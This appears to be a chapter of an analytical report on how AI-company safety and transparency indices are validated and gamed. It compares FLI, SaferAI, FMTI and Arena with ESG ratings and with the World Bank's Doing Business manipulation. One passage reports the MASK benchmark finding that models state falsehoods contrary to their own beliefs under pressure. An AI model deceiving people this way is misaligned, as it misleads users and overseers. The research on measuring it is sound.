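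A "trust score" that averages provenance, accuracy and style can't be calibrated, because there is no fact to check a score of 0.8 against. Its makers could instead publish the probability that the item is AI-generated and the probability that its main claim is false. Testers could check both probabilities, and readers could decide how much each one matters.

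## Comparison with rival indices, earlier editions and real outcomes

Nobody knows a company's true level of safety, so an index maker cannot check the scores against it. The maker can still compare the index with rival indices, its own earlier editions, and events it ought to predict.

### Google DeepMind and Meta on three indices

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 compared with 1.32.

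Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only the commitments in a company's safety framework, while the other two indices also count things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit risk modelling and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". On this account the indices don't contradict each other, because a company can write firmer promises than a rival and still do less safety work.

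FLI's grades mostly support this. Across its six domains, Google DeepMind's letter grades total 5.4 points more than Meta's, and only 0.3 points of that gap come from the safety frameworks domain.

That explanation doesn't account for the last 0.3 points, though. FLI uses SaferAI's indicator structure and some of its evidence for that domain, so the two ratings are meant to measure nearly the same thing. FLI's reviewers gave both companies a D+ in July 2025. They put Google DeepMind a full letter ahead in December 2025 (C+ to D+) and one step ahead in July 2026 (C to C-). Some of this may come from new versions of the frameworks, and some must come from people reading similar documents differently.

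SaferAI rates Meta only slightly above Google DeepMind overall. Meta leads on risk identification (23% to 22%), risk analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%), while Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment (27% to 20%). Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to about 32% would make their overall scores equal.

Across all the companies they share, the indices agree more than this one pair suggests:

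| Indices | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLI (July 2026) and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| FLI (July 2026) and FMTI 2025 | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and FMTI 2025 | 6 | 0.54 |

With so few companies, two of them swapping ranks can change these figures a lot. The indices also share sources. FLI uses both SaferAI's material and AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, so agreement between FLI and AI Lab Watch about Google DeepMind is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

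Readers therefore need to know what kind of safety a "safety" score covers. Google DeepMind and Meta are about equal on the firmness of their written promises, but Google DeepMind scores higher on two partly overlapping indices of wider efforts against catastrophic risk. These results don't show whose models are less likely to hurt someone.

### How ESG ratings disagree

Investors have had the same problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlated at 0.92.

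To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They calculated each agency's score for every company in every category, and estimated the weights that best reproduced the agency's published ratings. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two agencies both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits | 56% |
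| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and the other ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more weight | 6% |

The split depends partly on how the categories are drawn. If "labour practices" were two categories, one for turnover and one for lawsuits, the disagreement in the first row would count as scope. But weights account for only a small share of the disagreement, even though much of the argument about composite indices concerns them. Most of the disagreement would have remained if all six agencies had used the same weights.

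Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", which is the halo effect at the level of whole organisations. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others too.

SaferAI attributes its disagreement with other indices to differences in scope. The ESG results give reason to suspect that differences in measurement also contribute, and the grades for safety frameworks are consistent with this. Nobody can yet do the full calculation for AI companies because FLI doesn't publish scores for individual indicators.

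Agreement between rival indices would not show that they are valid either. Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings agreed closely, yet both agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

### The FMTI's 17-point fall

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They also note that the indicators, the companies and the method of collecting information all changed between the two editions.

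The effect of the changed set of companies is easy to calculate from the scores in both editions:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |
| All | 57.9 | 40.7 |

The average score of the nine companies included in both years fell by only 6 points. The other 11 points of the overall fall come from replacing five fairly transparent developers with four secretive ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). The newcomers' low scores are real information about the industry, but they don't show that any company became more secretive.

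The 6 points are a mixture too. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 accounts for 4 of them. Mistral wrote its own transparency report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the research team had to compile one, and the same is true of Anthropic. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by just 2 points on average. That average hides large movements in both directions, with IBM up 31 points and Meta down 29. (One passage of the paper puts Meta's fall at 23, which is its change since 2023.)

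A company that doesn't write a report may be retreating from transparency, but its decision also affects how much researchers can find. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted submitted reports in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released code or terms of use, where it should matter less who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. On the full index, the others scored only about half as much as the companies with their own reports. Companies that don't write reports therefore seem less open in general, but part of the gap on the full index probably comes from the method.

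Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague list of its model's capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically optimised for late in training. Others became easier to satisfy, because a company can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. The net effect of these changes on the average score is unknown.

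The unchanged indicators give the best evidence that the companies changed their practices, because changes in the scoring can't explain differences there. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025, neither disclosed this information. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it disclosed only the type of chip and the total hours of use. Mistral's flagship went from an open-weight model to a closed one.

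These cases are only examples. Nine companies and nine unchanged indicators allow 81 direct comparisons, and counting the changes in each direction would show whether withdrawals outnumber new disclosures. The count would still miss some losses of detail that don't affect scores. For example, AI21 Labs used to give exact numbers for two kinds of chip and now gives a rough total of 1,500 processors and an approximate split, but its score did not change.

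Index makers can avoid most of this uncertainty by using both sets of indicators in the year they switch. If $S^{\text{old}}$ and $S^{\text{new}}$ are a company's scores on the two sets, then

$$S^{\text{new}}_{2025}-S^{\text{old}}_{2024}=\big(S^{\text{new}}_{2025}-S^{\text{old}}_{2025}\big)+\big(S^{\text{old}}_{2025}-S^{\text{old}}_{2024}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new indicators, and the second is the change in score on the old ones. If a company scored 60 in 2024, and in 2025 scored 55 on the old indicators and 40 on the new ones, the new indicators account for 15 of the 20 points it lost. This comparison requires a second round of scoring, but only once.

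### Three editions of FLI's index

FLI has changed its index more gradually, and says that its largely stable indicators let it track companies over time. Here are the scores from its last three editions:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
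| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. DeepSeek may have changed that much, since FLI noted in December that its employees had become more outspoken about risk. But in that edition FLI also gave reviewers a new explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce bias in the grading, and two reviewers joined, including the Beijing-based researcher Yi Zeng. Z.ai's score rose sharply at the same time. By July 2026 two other reviewers had left and Robert Trager had joined, and all three Chinese companies scored lower. The published grades can't separate the effect of the companies' conduct from the effects of the new guidance and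 the changes in reviewers.

The indicators also changed between editions, which the totals don't show. In December 2025 FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on new models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also moved the lobbying indicator from the governance domain, where it was one of five, to information sharing, where it became one of ten. If a reviewer weighs indicators equally, this move halves the indicator's influence on the total. The July 2026 edition added the indicators on safety incidents and military use.

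Ranks are even harder to compare over time than scores. One of FLI's key findings in July 2026 is that Meta improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score rose by 0.22, but Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below that.

FLI could estimate how much its grading standards have drifted by asking returning reviewers to regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets without seeing their old grades.

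### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The hardest test for an index is whether it predicts real outcomes. The best-known recent case is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, ranking the United States first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Within a year, both countries had some of the highest recorded death rates from COVID-19 in the world.

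In an early study, Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well wealthy OECD countries responded to COVID-19. Another early study, by Aitken and colleagues (2020), found that it did predict the burden of the disease, "but in the opposite direction". Countries that had scored higher had more cases and deaths.

These studies used reported figures, which tend to be more complete in well-prepared countries. Suppose one country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 80% of them, while another has 200 and records 20%. The reported rates are 80 and 40, so the first country appears to have twice the death rate of the second when it actually has half. High-scoring countries also tend to have more old people, who were far more likely to die if infected, and more international travel, which brought the virus in early.

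Two later studies tried to correct for such differences and came to different conclusions. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, used estimated infections and fatality rates for 177 countries. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either outcome. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths, the number above what is normally expected, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, though that doesn't make their adjustments wrong.

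Excess deaths are probably the better outcome measure, because they include people who died without a test. But many countries don't register deaths reliably, so researchers had to estimate the excess with models. Rich countries also score higher on the index and have advantages unrelated to preparedness, so ignoring income makes the index look more predictive than it is. Adjusting for income may make it look less predictive than it is, because countries spend some of their income on preparedness. The index may contain some information about deaths, but too little to show up without careful adjustment or to justify trusting its top two places.

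The index's developers replied in 2020 that it measures whether a country has the tools to respond, and that leaders still have to use them. This fairly describes what they scored, but it is also an admission that the index measured something narrower than many readers had assumed. The same limit would apply to scoring a company with an excellent safety framework that its executives can override.

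### Safety benchmarks and general capability

FLI's current harms domain relies partly on safety benchmarks, so it may partly measure how capable a company's models are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing* by summarising each model's results on ordinary capability tests in one number, the first principal component, and correlating that number with the model's results on safety benchmarks.

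Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its scores on these benchmarks just by building a bigger model, and present the result as progress on safety. Calibration error, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was only weakly related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored worse because they had more of that knowledge.

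As with model size, a high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. But such a benchmark is weak evidence of how much effort a developer has put into safety, which many readers of a company index want to know.

The models in that study are now old, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. Later work has tried to separate accuracy from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. A model was counted as dishonest if it contradicted its own stated belief, whether or not that belief was true. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, so a benchmark that measured honesty by counting true answers would have wrongly rated them as more honest.

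The benchmarks that FLI added in December 2025 include tests of calibration and honesty under pressure, which should make its domain on current harms less dependent on capability. FLI could check this by correlating each of its four benchmark indicators with a general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### AgentPulse's test on left-out signals

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested part of its composite index against data not used in that part. The index scores 50 AI agents, such as coding assistants, on four factors: benchmark results (35% of the weight), adoption (25%), what people write about the agent online (20%) and the health of the software project behind it (20%).

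An index that counts downloads will naturally correlate with other signs of popularity. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the adoption and project-health factors, and checked whether benchmarks and online sentiment alone were related to three measures of use. They did this for the 35 agents with a public code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share software:

| Measure of use | Rank correlation |
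|---|---|
| GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) | 0.52 |
| Questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.49 |
| Installations in VS Code, a code editor | 0.44 |

The last figure is the weakest evidence because only 11 of the 35 agents had any installations. For GitHub stars, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.73, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

Leaving out signals that overlap with the targets is good practice, and few index makers do it. But the test covers factors with only 55% of the weight, so it doesn't validate the full index. Its targets also measure popularity. A popular agent may be unreliable, and popularity may affect what people write online. About 5% of the texts behind the sentiment scores came from Stack Overflow and GitHub's discussion pages, so a small overlap with the targets remains.

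The choice of agents matters more. Across all 50 agents, adoption was almost unrelated to benchmark results (0.05) and slightly negatively related to sentiment (−0.29). The positive results come from a subset that excludes closed products such as OpenAI Codex and Devin, which have strong benchmark results but no public repository and so no stars to count. The finding may well hold for open projects but not for agents in general.

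The full index had a correlation of 0.03 with results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, across the 11 agents with published scores. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the closed products, which get zero for adoption because outsiders can't observe it. They treat the comparison as exploratory, which is right with 11 agents, but it is still a reason for caution about using the index to find the most capable agent.

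They also state in advance what would prove them wrong, such as a study in which developers' choice of tools correlated above 0.9 with benchmark scores alone, or a failure to repeat the GitHub result on new agents. Makers of company indices could usefully do the same.

### Company grades and later incidents

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any AI company index predicts later incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make companies substantially safer, but they present the link between framework quality and lower risk as an assumption.

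FLI's grades allow a very rough check of whether companies with better safety frameworks later have better outcomes, because FLI describes its domain on current harms as covering demonstrated outcomes. Across the eight companies in both editions, the correlation between framework grades in December 2025 and current harms grades in July 2026 is 0.47, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.88. The correlation comes entirely from the three leading companies. Among the other five, xAI and Meta had the best framework grades (D+), but Alibaba Cloud, with an F, did better than either on current harms. Some reviewers may also have graded both domains, which would raise the correlation through a halo effect.

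An overall score can hide a useful warning. In December 2025 xAI ranked fourth of eight companies overall but was the only one with an F for current harms. Around the turn of the year, people used its Grok chatbot to mass-generate abusive images. The domain grade would have been a better guide to that risk than the rank, though a single case chosen in hindsight proves very little.

A proper test would need a list of incidents compiled by people who hadn't seen the grades. It would also have to adjust for the number of users, since a product with a billion users will have more incidents than an equally safe one with a million. Uneven reporting is as much of a problem here as it was with COVID-19. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, so a simple count would make it look less safe for disclosing them. FLI's newest edition now includes incidents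 as an indicator, so the December 2025 edition, with evidence up to 8 November, would be a cleaner starting point.

The number of companies is the hardest limit to get around. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

companies. For a correlation of 0.5 that is 29, and with FLI's nine the chance of detecting it is only about 27%. Researchers could get more data by following the same companies over several editions, although repeated scores for one company are far from independent. They could also predict narrower outcomes that occur more often, such as whether a company publishes a promised evaluation on time.

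## How scored companies and index makers respond to incentives

An index that predicted outcomes well when nobody paid attention to it may stop doing so once companies care about their scores. A company can raise its score by improving the property the index makers want to measure, or by improving only the indicator. When improving only the indicator is easier, publishing the index weakens the link between the score and that property.

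### Two ways to earn a point

Suppose that two companies' scores match their real safety practices before an index becomes well known. Each further outside safety test then costs \$200,000 and earns one point. Rewriting policy documents to include the phrases graders look for costs only \$20,000 per point, but can earn at most 15 points. Company A pays for tests and company B rewrites its documents:

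| | Score before | Spending | Score after | Score its practice deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | \$1,000,000 on 5 tests | 55 | 55 |
| Company B | 40 | \$300,000 on documents | 55 | 40 |

The gap in practice has grown from 10 points to 15, but the two companies now have the same score. If A had also rewritten its documents, it would lead by 70 to 55. The order would be right, though both scores would be 15 points too high. The ranking is therefore most distorted when companies differ in how willing or able they are to raise their scores by rewriting documents.

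For a slightly more general version, let a company gain $r$ points from real work and $p$ points from presentation, at costs of $ar^2/2$ and $bp^2/2$, so that each further point costs more than the last. If a point is worth $v$ to the company, its best choice is $r=v/a$ and $p=v/b$, and the share of its gain that is real is

$$\frac{r}{r+p}=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If presentation is ten times cheaper than real work ($a=10b$), only 9% of the gain is real. The share doesn't depend on $v$, so more publicity increases real work and window-dressing in the same proportion, although higher stakes can reduce the real work if the same staff do both jobs. An index maker who wants a better ratio has to make presentation more expensive, for example by checking claims. Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is thus a little too strong, because how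 far the measure deteriorates depends on the costs.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies each year on how easily firms could register property, pay taxes and deal with other regulations, and few indices have had as much influence on those they scored. Sandefur and Wadhwa report in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that the Bank boasted that countries often designed reform programmes specifically to improve their rankings.

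A reasonable defence of the index is that if a government cuts the time needed to register a company, the company's owners benefit whatever the government's motive was. But a better rank is weak evidence that the reform worked, because the government was aiming for the rank. Asking firms how long they waited would give better evidence.

Ranks also moved for reasons unrelated to what governments did. Business Recorder reported that Chile fell from 34th in 2014, when the socialist Michelle Bachelet became president, to 57th by 2017. In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile for changes of method that had "conveyed the wrong impression" of its business conditions. Romer also told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Bachelet's government, but withdrew the accusation before resigning on 24 January, according to a note introducing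 a reply by the Bank's Shanta Devarajan. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had overseen the index, told Quartz that the changes were transparent improvements and called the idea that they targeted Chile "wholly without merit".

Sandefur and Wadhwa recomputed the rankings for 2006 to 2018 with one method and one set of countries. They found that changes of method had caused Chile's swings, while its laws and policies had barely changed. Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018) reproduced a chart by Romer that uses the old method. On it, Chile's rank falls under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and then stays nearly flat under Bachelet. The published ranks had shown almost the opposite. Even an honest change of method would lead voters and investors to the same wrong conclusion.

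### How staff changed the 2018 and 2020 editions

Two later cases did involve deliberate changes. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers searched 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, to investigate them. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how China's rank changed shortly before publication, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital.

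The finished draft of the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved in absolute terms, but countries close to it had improved more. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. They then considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, which would have lifted other countries too. Finally, a small group looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which moved it up seven places to 78th.

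One of the three changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so either score was defensible by itself. The staff were at fault because they had chosen the rank first and then looked for scores that would produce it. An outsider who recomputed the index from the published data would have found nothing wrong.

The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan first on its list of the countries that had improved most. Staff checked Jordan's data, found them correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead so that it would overtake Jordan. They also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lost nearly two points and its place on the list.

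Machen and colleagues attribute the change for China to pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and her adviser Simeon Djankov. They attribute the 2020 changes to Djankov, who by then supervised the index. They found no proof that Kim had ordered illegitimate changes. Djankov denied revising the 2018 report and said the decision on Azerbaijan was correct. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

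The Bank also had a financial interest in the results. It sold governments advice on economic reform, some of it on the conditions that Doing Business measured, and Saudi Arabia was an important customer. A better rank made the advice look effective. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can give the impression that countries pay for a higher rank.

According to the World Bank, management paused the next edition and began a series of audits after staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The Bank's board released the lawyers' findings on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the Bank discontinued the index.

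### What B-READY changed

The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), has three separate measures: the quality of regulations, public services, and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. Lawder (2024) reported for Reuters that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led on one measure in the first edition, which covered 50 economies. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, experts supply the information for the first two measures, and surveys of firms supply it for the third. A government that passes a good law and never applies it should therefore do well on regulation and badly on efficiency.

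Having three measures also makes any one rank less important, though newspapers can still report who came first on each. Some averaging remains. eTrade for all explains that each topic, such as international trade, gets the mean of its three scores.

B-READY could still repeat the mistake made with Chile. According to the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025*, the Bank is refining the method during the first three years. The number of economies grew to 101 in the interim edition, and a full edition is planned for 2026. The Bank publishes a methodology handbook for each edition, so outsiders can see what changed, but to tell whether a country has improved, they would also need its earlier scores recalculated with the new method.

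### How companies responded to the FMTI

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) provides better evidence than most indices of how companies respond to being scored. In 2024, when its makers first asked companies for reports, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. All eight developers scored in both editions improved, AI21 Labs by 50 points and OpenAI by one.

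A transparency index measures disclosure, so these gains are real improvements. They are also responses to the index, because companies disclosed the information it scores. Several of these disclosures took little effort. Wan and colleagues mention companies that gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. Companies made very little progress on harder items, such as giving outsiders access to the data. Researchers would have to look for new disclosures on subjects outside the index to find out whether companies had become more open in general.

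Some of the new openness was also short-lived. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but disclosed none of these for the model scored in 2025.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites a study that comes closer to showing that publication causes improvement. An audit had found that three face recognition systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, researchers found that the gaps had narrowed considerably in these three systems, while two systems outside the original audit had gaps about as large as the first three originally had. The rise in the index's own scores is harder to interpret because its makers changed how they collected information at the same time.

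A company can also respond by refusing to take part. For the 2025 edition, the FMTI team scored six companies that had submitted no report, but Microsoft, which had submitted one in 2024, declined and dropped out of the index. If companies can avoid bad scores by refusing, the average will overstate how well the industry performs. Index makers can prevent this by scoring important companies from public information whether or not they cooperate.

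All five companies in the 2025 edition that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored in the middle group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid low marks but gain little from high ones. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would all fall in the seven-company middle group less than 2% of the time. But the pattern could be seen only after the scores were in, and the same group includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, non-members that submitted no reports.

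The individual indicators support a related explanation, that companies disclose what is easy and low-risk to share. Nine of the 13 companies name their computing provider, a disclosure that Wan and colleagues consider especially easy for most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about the data, labour and computing behind their models, where openness could help competitors or people suing over copyright. A company that chose its disclosures this way would end up in the middle of the ranking even if it never looked at it.

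SaferAI's ratings may give companies another easy way to raise their scores. Stelling and colleagues publish suggestions for improvement for every company and criterion. A company can use them to build a better safety process or just to improve the wording of its documents, and either would raise a rating based only on documents by the same amount. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation.

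### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers of AI models have a more direct way to raise a score, which is to submit many versions and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model rated $R_i$ beats one rated $R_j$ with probability

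$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons of model answers on Chatbot Arena and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Neither company had to publish results for versions it didn't release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

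Selecting the best result can raise a score by luck, even when the versions are equally good. In that case, if each rating has a standard error of $s$, the best of two will be $0.56s$ too high on average, the best of 10 about $1.5s$ and the best of 50 about $2.2s$. Selection can also raise a score because the versions differ and the developer finds the one that Arena's users like most.

Arena replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that even this disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes per model against evenly matched opponents, the standard error $s$ is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

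Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena correctly objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. The real size remains unknown because outsiders can't see the scores of the unreleased versions.

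The researchers also tested the live leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlap, as Arena pointed out, but a developer who keeps only the better result exploits this kind of random difference. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

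Even a real difference between versions may be a poor measure of general quality. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of this data rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. ArenaHard results normally follow Arena ratings closely, but this may not hold for models trained on Arena data.

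Arena has since changed its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every developer test several versions and keeps a tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes have arrived after its release. Waiting for new votes deals well with luck, because those votes played no part in choosing the version, but not with versions tuned to please Arena's voters, who also cast the new votes. Arena still sends the results of unreleased versions only to their developers. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish all of these results and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Willison had similarly objected to Arena's first reply, arguing that leaving scores unpublished hides useful information about how well a developer is doing.

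Arena's public *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an indicator that rewarded the wrong thing. Until September 2026, Arena's "steerability" score for AI agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right from the start earned none. The new definition counts every turn Arena can judge, and Arena has promised to recalculate old scores.

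### Index makers with ties to those they score

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, but their description of the scoring process doesn't mention anyone stepping aside from scoring G42. G42's third place depends on its 38% for governance, the second-highest score in that dimension. On the other three dimensions alone, it would be fifth. Outsiders can partly check the ranking using the published reasoning, and they could learn a lot by rescoring just the governance criteria for G42, Meta and Google DeepMind.

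The FMTI has a smaller problem of this kind. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, joined Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final before then, that Klyman took no further part in the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Nothing suggests that he favoured Google, whose score fell by six points. But people usually discuss a job before they start it, so a stricter rule would require researchers to stop scoring a company as soon as those discussions begin.

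### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Warns readers | Readers can't tell how much to adjust the score |
| Recusal | Removes the interested person's judgement | Colleagues may still want to please that person or a client |
| Published reasoning | Exposes errors and inconsistent scoring | Companies learn which phrases earn points |
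| Company rebuttal | Finds evidence that scorers missed | Companies don't report points they didn't deserve |
| Outside audit | Can uncover altered data and broken rules | A purely statistical audit takes the data as given |
| Hidden or rotating test items | Makes memorised answers useless | Editions become harder to compare |

Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards and probably the weakest. Recusal is better where a team has enough people, but it wouldn't have protected Doing Business, because the pressure came from the top of the organisation. Statistical audits like those of the Joint Research Centre would probably have missed the changes to China's data, since each altered value was plausible. To detect them, an auditor would have needed a record of every change made after the team approved the draft, and the reason for each.

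Machen and colleagues recommend such procedures, including written rules, regular outside audits and access to the data for researchers. Written rules also protect staff. Employees believed that some late changes to the 2020 edition broke with the Bank's practice, but they couldn't point to a written rule against the changes, and many feared retaliation if they objected.

They also suggest that nobody outside the team should see the ranking until it is final. Index makers can still allow rebuttals by showing each company only the evidence and item scores that concern it. The company can then correct mistakes without knowing how many points it needs to overtake a rival. To catch errors in the company's favour, the makers could recheck a random sample of the points they awarded.

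Rotating items suit tests of models better than indices of companies. Arena's users constantly write new prompts, so memorising old ones is of limited use, although a model can still learn the style that voters prefer. An index of companies has to announce its indicators if it wants companies to act on them. Its makers can instead keep secret which claims they will verify. Suppose that they check each claim with probability $q$, that an undetected false claim earns one point, and that a detected one costs $k$ points. Making false claims then loses points on average only if

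$$k>\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The penalty has to exceed 9 points if the makers check 10% of claims, but only one point if they check half. Checking a claim about internal practice requires access to the company, which few index makers have, so for now they could apply such a rule mainly to claims that outsiders can test.
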